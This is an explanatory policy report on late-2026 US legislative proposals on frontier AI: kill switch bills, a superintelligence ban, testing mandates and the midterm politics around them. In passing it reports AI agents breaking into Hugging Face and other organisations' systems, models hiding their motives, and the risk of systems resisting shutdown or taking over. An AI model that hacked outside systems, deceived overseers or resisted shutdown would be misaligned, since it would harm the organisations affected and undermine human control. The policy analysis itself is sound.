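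Even an order given in good faith could do harm, because a sudden shutdown could disrupt hospitals or power companies that rely on the model. Criminals or foreign spies would also want to get hold of the switch. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, exaggerates in arguing that the switch itself would bring disaster. The bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but it does not require the companies that depend on AI to have a backup.

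Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. The House bill does specify who can order a shutdown, but it is vague about what a shutdown includes, and it defines when one can be ordered so broadly that it does little to restrain the Secretary.

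### Supporters' answers

Supporters reply that the present situation is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that no law guarantees that the companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Lieu wants the government to have a clear legal process for stopping rogue models. This is a good answer to fears of political misuse, because the administration has already taken a model off the market without such a process. The answer would be stronger if the bill also restricted the use of export controls.

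Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network answered those who fear for innovation by saying, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects customers to trust developers who can stop their own agents. That is plausible when the customers are banks or hospitals, but if a kill switch attracts customers, companies have a reason to build one without a law. The better argument for requiring one by law is that some companies would otherwise cut corners under pressure from rivals.

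In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argues for government involvement. Someone outside a company who noticed a serious problem might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. An official with legal authority would not need to persuade them. Under the House bill, however, DHS officials would still have to consult two other agencies, make a finding and contact the company, which would carry out the shutdown itself.

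Supporters can back the bill without believing that a switch would stop a superintelligence. ControlAI's Connor Leahy called it "a great step" but said that the risk of extinction needed more work. That assessment is about right. A tested shutdown procedure would limit the damage from agents like those of July, and it would cost large developers little compared with what they spend on computing.

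### Who backs the bills, and where they stand

The House bill's sponsors listed five supporters, all from advocacy groups. They also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed way to shut down powerful AI. That result concerns companies' ability to shut a model down, so it does not show the same support for letting DHS order a shutdown.

No AI company was on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for regulation in general, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's call for standards of human control fits well with a required switch. But a company can want a switch and still oppose letting the government use it. DHS was not on the list either, although *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026), a reprint of Politico's first report on the bill, made the department's new authority the main news.

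Kennedy had less visible backing. He told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to regulate AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor.

In early December 2026, neither bill looked close to becoming law. Neither had received a floor vote before the midterm elections. Lieu hoped to pass his bill in 2026, but only a few weeks remained before both bills would lapse on January 3.

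## The bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid companies from building the most dangerous models, whereas the kill switch bills are about stopping a model that has already gone wrong. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

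### An announcement and a bill

Reports give two dates for the bill because its sponsors announced it with a short summary on September 3 and released the full text on September 23. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) treated the announcement as the bill's introduction, but the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the bill "forthcoming". The Senate version is S. 5493.

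In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had already announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The September announcement made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

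The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to have changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. News reports on the September 23 text say a system has to outperform people. A system that only matches people is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, so the first definition could have outlawed a product already on sale.

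### What the bill would ban and pause

The bill has three categories. The descriptions below come from *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) and *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

| Category | Definition | Rule | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Ban | Permanent |
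| Systems with a "precursor characteristic" | Has any of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Ban | Presumably permanent |
| Advanced AI | Trained with 10^25 or more computing operations | Pause, then licensing | Until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

The precursor traits include the ability to automate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system's ability to deceive people or modify its own functions would also count, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits.

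This second category would have the most immediate effect. Researchers have already caught models trying to hide their motives, so the deception trait, read literally, could cover most leading models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause small, specialised models, but a general model capable of running medical research would probably have at least one of the forbidden traits.

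The threshold for the pause is a tenth of California's and the same as the one at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. By common estimates, GPT-4 used about twice that much computing in 2023, so the pause would stop work on many models well behind the frontier. It would also become easier to avoid as training methods improve. If they became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about 10^25 operations after two years. The ban on precursor traits does not have this weakness, because it depends on what a system can do.

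### What would end the pause

The pause would start immediately, with no fixed end date. A new department could take a long time to become "fully staffed", and large agencies almost always have vacancies. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law in 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulated and then write the rules.

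The president would nominate the department's head, subject to a Senate vote. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed it could rush through weak rules. President Trump would be far more likely to rush through weak rules.

Neither condition requires anyone to have learned how to control advanced AI. In November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His condition is more demanding and fits the danger better, but it would be harder to write into law because experts would disagree about when developers had met it.

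### The department, the penalties and other countries

Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. A board of experts would advise the department.

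The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. This power has the same weakness as a kill switch, because a system able to disempower humanity could probably resist deletion. The ban would therefore have to stop such a system during development.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to operate. They compare these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a bomb, though, an AI developer often doesn't know what a model can do until after training it. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk,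 so an engineer who trained a model knowing that it might turn out to have a forbidden trait could be prosecuted.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the new department would work on them with the State Department. It would also tighten export controls. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, Casar said the controls would stop hardware, technology and knowledge that could produce superintelligence from leaving the country. The pause inside the United States would take effect even if other countries had not agreed.

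### Testing the definition on three cases

A model that beats experts at mathematics but can't do physical work would not count as superintelligence unless it could also plan humanity's disempowerment, because mathematics alone is not "most domains". Its physical limits don't matter, because the definition concerns cognitive performance. A broader model is harder to classify, because the answer depends on which people it has to beat. A model that outperforms a typical adult in nine domains out of ten, but the best experts in only four, would be superintelligent only if the comparison were with typical adults. The answer also depends on how officials divide knowledge into domains.

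Suppose ten models, each trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, work together and outperform people at most tasks. Each model is below the threshold for the pause, although training all ten took 5 × 10^25 operations. The definition of superintelligence refers to a system, so the team would count if the department treated it as one system. That would be sensible, since users would see only the combined result. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were meant to work separately, so a developer could end up running a team without planning to. The September 3 summary covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, and connecting several models might count as that kind of change.

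The bill clearly covers a model that a company keeps in-house. It bans building superintelligence as well as deploying it, and its rule on precursor traits applies to both internal and external deployment. This is an advantage over Senator Kennedy's kill switch bill, which applies to models for sale. The department would still have to find out that the model existed, which would depend on inspections and on employees willing to report it.

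The department would probably make the first decision in all three cases, but courts would make the final one. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. To send anyone to prison, prosecutors would also have to convince a jury that the system was illegal and that the defendant had been at least reckless. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by naming specific tests, though developers might then train models to score just below the limit.

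### The poll

On September 9 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported the proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. Common Dreams, which reported these results, did not give the exact question or name a sponsor for the poll.

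With 1,300 respondents, the sampling error is roughly three percentage points either way, too small to change the finding that a clear majority answered favourably. If about 450 of the respondents were Republicans, the error for that group is closer to five points, and a majority of Republicans would still be in favour.

The wording could matter much more. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg asked Americans whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and 62% said no. When he asked whether it should "forbid" them, only 46% said yes. Mentioning a downside can have an even larger effect. In January 2003 the Pew Research Center found 68% in favour of military action in Iraq and 25% against, the same split as in the AI poll. Support fell to 43% when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

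Most voters have thought little about superintelligence, so their answers to a poll question about the Sanders and Casar bill may depend heavily on whether it mentions the risk of losing control of AI or mentions prison sentences, delayed medicines and competition from China. Naming Sanders would probably lower Republican support. The proposal also combines a pause with a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause might still have said yes.

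The survey came out two weeks before the bill's text, so respondents were not judging the final definitions or the 10^25 threshold. It is good evidence that voters in both parties like the general idea, but weak evidence that they would support this bill after a campaign against it.

### The case for a ban

Supporters mainly argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning one strongly supports this. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to keep those promises. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which paused some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face. But Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise, so the companies' commitments are a poor substitute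 for a law.

The other argument is that a mistake could be permanent. Regulators usually learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Suppose a safe superintelligence would bring benefits for 1,000 years. Waiting a year would give up a thousandth of them, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure would weigh that year very differently.

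This reasoning supports a long delay better than a permanent ban. At some point, waiting longer would no longer make superintelligence much safer, but people would still be missing its benefits. Supporters can reply that Congress could repeal the ban if researchers solved the problem. But repeal would be slow, and companies would have less reason to pay for the research if its results might never be legal to use.

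### The case against

The bill would prevent some benefits that could come from AI systems far less capable than superintelligence. It would forbid a model that speeds up AI research, even though such a model could also speed up research on making AI safe. Exempting supervised safety research would help, but a company could describe almost any research as safety work.

The most detailed objection, from Reason, is that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The first precursor trait on the bill's list is the ability to automate "the process" of AI research and development or to "greatly accelerate" it. The sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision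 in August, up from 1% five months earlier. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research.

A defence lawyer could argue that a model which automates many tasks has not automated "the process". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan draws the same distinction. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and thinks this keeps them in control. But the bill also covers great acceleration, and a doubling could easily qualify. Reason's objection is right about the text, although some supporters would say banning such models is the bill's purpose. Sanders and Casar should at least say so plainly, because voters who hear "ban superintelligence" probably won't expect it to cover a model that programmers use every day.

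Narayanan considers fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which people no longer have enough points at which to intervene, a "more important and tractable" target for regulators than superintelligence or computing thresholds. For example, a law could require people to approve each new generation of models. Inspectors could check compliance more easily than they could check whether a system beats humans in most domains, though approval might become a formality if the reviewers did not understand what they were approving.

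Critics also expect a ban to push development abroad or underground. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* repeats the argument that a ban would be "unilateral disarmament" and that a government cannot outlaw computational reasoning any more than it can outlaw mathematics. The comparison with mathematics is weak because the bill forbids building certain systems, and the largest ones need data centres that would be hard to hide.

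The worry about other countries is stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo puts America's lead over China at about six months, and setting up a new department would probably take longer. A pause by the United States alone could therefore use up the whole lead. Casar responds by pointing to Cold War diplomacy, and Sanders cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. But Reagan negotiated that treaty before dismantling American missiles.

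A treaty might be workable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) concluded that a proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but found no political will for one. Congress could set the American pause to expire unless China joined, which would give both governments a reason to negotiate.

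### The October 2025 statement

Proposals to limit superintelligence date back to debates early this century among thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*. In the best-known public appeal, the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

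The statement set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The bill has neither condition. Its ban on superintelligence is permanent, and its pause on less capable models could end without any consensus on safety.

The statement also described superintelligence more narrowly, as able to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The bill requires only "most" domains or tasks, and it adds the rules on precursor traits and computing power. Someone could sign the statement and still oppose the bill over its effect on existing models. The statement was easier to support because it left the difficult work of definition and enforcement to legislators. Still, its conditions for lifting a ban are better than the bill's because they address the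 reason for the ban.

### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. He was speaking for himself, and neither company endorsed the bill.

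Even some AI safety advocates had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had backed the House kill switch bill, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Trump took the opposite position from the sponsors. The day before they released the text, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

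Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. In early December 2026, the bill had almost no chance of passing before it lapsed on January 3.

In an interview released on November 11, Casar said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. That text, Reason notes, mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so Casar would still have to write a definition for the skinny bill.

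## How Congress responded before the midterm elections

Sanders and Casar's bill was one of many proposals that members of Congress promoted after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. Within three days, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. But Congress passed no law on frontier AI before the midterm elections on November 3, and had still passed none by early December. Republican leaders did not want to hurry, and the members who wanted a law disagreed about what it should do.

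### The first calls for action

The day after Coxon's post, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, made the most dramatic request, writing that Congress should hold a special session on AI. The president can call Congress back on extraordinary occasions, and party leaders can usually recall their own chamber, but none of them showed interest in her request. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described lawmakers as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

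Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, posted a five-step plan that included certifying new models, holding companies liable for harm and creating a federal agency. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus to support small AI businesses and work on federal rules. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the House kill switch bill, was more cautious than his Democratic partner, Ted Lieu, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking.

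Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI was "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt, because everyone wanted it, including the industry. But Meta opposed tight controls, and OpenAI had fought audit requirements in several states. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually lost credibility.

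### The proposed select committee

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, a special panel devoted to AI. Lieu had privately suggested the same thing to House Democratic leaders. On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a select committee to coordinate AI policy in the Senate, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

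The proposal addressed a real problem, because no single committee has jurisdiction over all AI policy. One pending bill would give new powers to the Department of Homeland Security, another to the Energy Department and a third to the Commerce Department, each overseen by different committees. But committees rarely like to give up jurisdiction, and some House members privately objected for that reason. Most of Solender's sources still thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of success.

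A select committee's influence would depend on the powers Congress gave it. The House's select committee on the climate crisis, which sat from 2019 until early 2023, could hold hearings and make recommendations but could not send bills to the floor. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, could send bills to both chambers, and it dominated nuclear policy for three decades. A panel like the climate committee would annoy fewer committee chairs but not remove the delays that Gallego wanted to avoid.

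The anonymous Democrat supported a select committee because it could "do that work for me", sparing the lawmaker's own staff from learning about AI in depth. But if the other committees still had to approve the bills, their members would be voting on a subject they had chosen not to study.

### Why no law followed

When these debates began, the House had only four working days left before the election. It was due to meet in the week of September 14 and then leave for six weeks. The Axios article *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) notes that big bipartisan laws now tend to follow crises, as the 2022 gun safety law did. That law passed quickly by recent standards but still took a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, so four days were unlikely to be enough for a bill regulating a whole industry.

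House leaders could have kept the chamber in session longer, but Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, scheduled a narrow bill on data centres for the last week and gave no sign of planning anything broader. He thought the talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated, and he feared that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. He also thought the companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

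In his answer, Johnson missed the main point of the July letter, that no company could realistically slow down alone, and ignored the antitrust risk of companies slowing down together. His worry about China was more reasonable, but most of the bills before Congress would not have stopped AI development. A testing requirement or a kill switch would delay a developer far less than a moratorium.

On September 14, President Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies.

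He was right about the power, as the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June had shown, but using it depended on officials noticing a problem and choosing to act. His opposition also made a vote less attractive to other Republicans, who would have had to break with him weeks before an election for a bill he could then veto.

Senate Republicans were more open to a law. Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. The bill built on a measure that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said no other bill had a chance of passing before 2027. OpenAI wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, with "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

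Cruz said the bill was about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That may have made agreement easier, since people can worry about terrorists without believing in rogue AI. But a law limited to those threats would not have covered the loss of control that Coxon and his colleagues were warning about.

Thune himself was unsure whether the bill would advance. John Barrasso of Wyoming, his deputy, doubted that anything would be ready for a vote, because time was short and the Senate had other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was retiring, rejected Trump's word "hoax", but wanted the industry to design its own rules first and Congress to turn some of them into law later.

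By the end of September the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had confirmed no committee would take up the bill before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text, and added that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

### The dispute over preemption

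The most comprehensive bipartisan bill, proposed by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and by now called the Frontier Act, still included the three-year ban on state laws that had drawn protests in June. The ban put off some Democrats and safety advocates who otherwise wanted federal rules. Trahan told a rally in Washington that her bill should "just be the start".

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard replacing them was too weak. She wanted strong standards and independent testing. Her condition is sensible because a federal law that required no more than the three state laws on frontier AI, and stopped states from going further, could leave the public less protected than if there were no federal law.

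Congress probably could not have avoided this dispute. Preemption is what companies and many Republicans most want from a federal AI law, so a bill without it would struggle to win enough Republican votes. But including it would lose Democratic votes unless the bill also had strong safety rules, which would put off Republicans who want light regulation. Members could probably find a compromise, such as preempting only the state rules that a federal law replaces, but they would need far longer than four days.

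Lack of time and opposition from Johnson and Trump were therefore enough to prevent a law in September. Disputes between committees mattered much less, since no major safety bill got far enough for them to determine whether it passed. Preemption will probably remain an obstacle longer than the others because it divides supporters of a federal law.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

An older proposal avoided that dispute by focusing on tests. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would order the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. The department has relevant experience because it runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons and is used to secret work.

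The scheme would work like this:

1. The department sets up the testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law.
2. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's, have to take part. They must hand over code, training data and model weights on request.
3. A developer that refuses may not deploy its model and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.
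4. Within about a year, the department recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress. It also has to consider options for managing superintelligence, which could include nationalisation.

The bill does not require models to pass its tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly, unless another law prohibited it. The minimum fine is a small fraction of the biggest companies' daily revenue. Because the ban applies to deployment, it would do less to restrict models that a company keeps in-house.

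The programme would be useful mainly as a source of evidence. Members of Congress had to rely largely on what the companies chose to disclose. Government scientists with access to the weights could tell them whether the companies' most alarming claims were true. CAISI already did some of this work under voluntary agreements, but companies could withdraw from them. Hawley said he was glad the administration was testing models informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

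In mid-September the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their bill. They argued that the summer's hacks had removed any doubt about what rogue agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". They did not get a vote before the election. As of early December, their bill was set to lapse on January 3 with the other bills.

### What reporters expected

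Most reporters in Washington expected early on that Congress would not pass AI legislation before the midterms. On September 15, Roll Call judged action unlikely because neither party had united behind a plan. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that senators did not expect any of the pending AI bills to move. The next morning, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window before the election "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill was impossible before the midterms and probably during the lame-duck session too. A few hours later, Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's own bill. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) described this as Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

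The less hopeful reports were right about the election deadline, although this was fairly easy to predict with four House days left. Kennedy's less certain forecast about the lame-duck session also looked accurate in early December. The more hopeful reports were less accurate. On September 10, Gold's sources thought the Klobuchar bill might appear as early as the following week, but by the end of the month it was unclear whether senators could introduce it before the election. On September 25, more than two weeks after the warnings, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) also reported little agreement among lawmakers.

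### Money in the campaign

AI companies and their critics had been preparing for the election since 2025. Much of their money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give to a candidate's campaign. Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes the main groups on each side.

| Group | Main backers | Aim |
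|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Elect candidates from both parties who favour light regulation |
| Meta's two super PACs | Meta | Oppose strict AI rules in California and other states |
| Public First and two allied super PACs | Anthropic, among others | Elect candidates from both parties who favour stronger rules |

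Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First in February 2026, and Earle later put the company's spending on the fight over AI rules at $40 million, which may include that gift. Public First was founded by two former House members, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. The group planned advertisements praising Republican senators interested in AI safety, including Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

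Brockman's role in a super PAC is awkward for OpenAI. He had helped launch the group, which attacks candidates who want stricter regulation, before he and Sam Altman called in the autumn for standards to keep people in control of AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants a single federal standard and opposes separate state rules. Voters could still reasonably question how strict a standard he wanted.

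The overall election result is weak evidence of which side's spending worked. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans, so each could claim allies in the new Congress whichever party won. A super PAC also has more influence in a primary, where few people vote and late advertising can decide the nominee, than in a national swing against the president's party. Heavy spending against one candidate may also discourage others from speaking about AI, and election results would not show that effect.

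### What voters thought about AI

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in NBC's exit polls called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Exit polls cover people who actually voted, but this question combined two subjects, so a voter worried about a data centre's water use and one afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. It also did not show whether voters wanted more regulation or less.

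The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, with almost no difference between the parties. Pew surveyed about 5,000 adults from a panel that it recruits at random, so the result is reliable, but people can be concerned about AI for many reasons, including fear of losing a job. The Future of Life Institute asked more directly about slowing AI development that autumn, and 64% of the 2,000 adults it surveyed thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence at the time, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

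These results and the Data for Progress poll on Sanders and Casar's bill make it fairly safe to conclude that most Americans would accept a slower pace of AI development. They are much weaker evidence of what voters would give up for it. In September, a member of Congress who disagreed with most voters by opposing regulation could still expect to win, as long as those voters cared more about prices or Trump. The exit poll is a reason to think that opposing regulation was becoming riskier.

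### The election result

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. On election night, Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) reported a net gain of four Senate seats, which guaranteed a majority of at least 51 to 49. In a November 19 letter, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote that the total could reach 56 seats, after wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the victory to frustration with Trump, so the election was hardly a referendum on AI.

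From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers. They could pass a safety bill in the House without any Republican votes, because a simple majority is enough there. They will also chair every committee. Cantwell, who wants independent testing, is next in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. House committees could order AI companies to hand over documents, for example about the break-in at Hugging Face, without a new law. Republicans will no longer be able to pass preemption on their own terms, since Democrats can keep it off the floor.

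Passing a safety law will still be hard. The table shows how many votes the Senate majority needs from the other party if all 100 senators vote.

| | Republicans with 53 seats (2026) | Democrats with 51 seats | Democrats with 56 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end debate on a bill (60 votes) | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| To override a veto (67 votes) | 14 | 16 | 11 |

Five extra seats make the first of these numbers much easier to reach, because Hawley has already sponsored a safety bill and supporters would need three more Republicans instead of eight. The seats help less against a veto. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding him would also take two thirds of the House, which almost certainly means winning over dozens of Republicans there. A law he opposes would therefore have to be part of something he needs, such as the annual defence bill, or be popular enough that he would rather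 sign it than veto it.

### Democrats' plans for January

Three days after Democrats won the election, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that they were preparing many new bills on AI systems and data centres. By December 4, they were arguing that action was needed because of AI's rapid growth, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

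AI also became an issue in the race to lead the Senate, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer of New York. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggesting a select committee. He wanted rules to hold companies accountable and independent evaluation of models, and he thought the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement. In late November, Gallego went further and called for a ban on AI that trains itself, safety checks before release and an agreement with China and Russia modelled on arms control, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026).

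Van Hollen replied with a plan of his own on November 23. He would move existing bipartisan bills through the Senate, set up a joint committee with the House and give the current committees more power to oversee the industry. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) lists mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers among the policies he supports. Starting with bipartisan bills makes sense, because any bill needs Republican votes in the Senate. The joint committee could take longer, since both chambers would have to agree on its powers.

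Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who work for a non-profit on AI policy, were more concerned about the process the Senate would follow. When Schumer last led the majority, in 2023, he conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private, including meetings with the heads of the big companies. Hickok and Rotenberg considered this a serious mistake and wanted open hearings in 2027. Some evidence about AI security has to stay secret because it could help attackers. But the September warnings included claims about what executives say in private, and senators could ask those executives to confirm or deny the claims in public, under oath.

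## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

With Congress unable to agree on a law, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on September 29, 2026. On October 4, he announced a task force to build on it. His administration had also been vetting new frontier models since the summer under a framework it would not publish. Neither effort rests on a new law, so both depend heavily on what the companies and officials choose to do.

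### How the accord came about

Two weeks before he signed, Trump had called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments for safeguards. Trump at first suggested that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. By the end of the month he had decided to let the companies take the lead.

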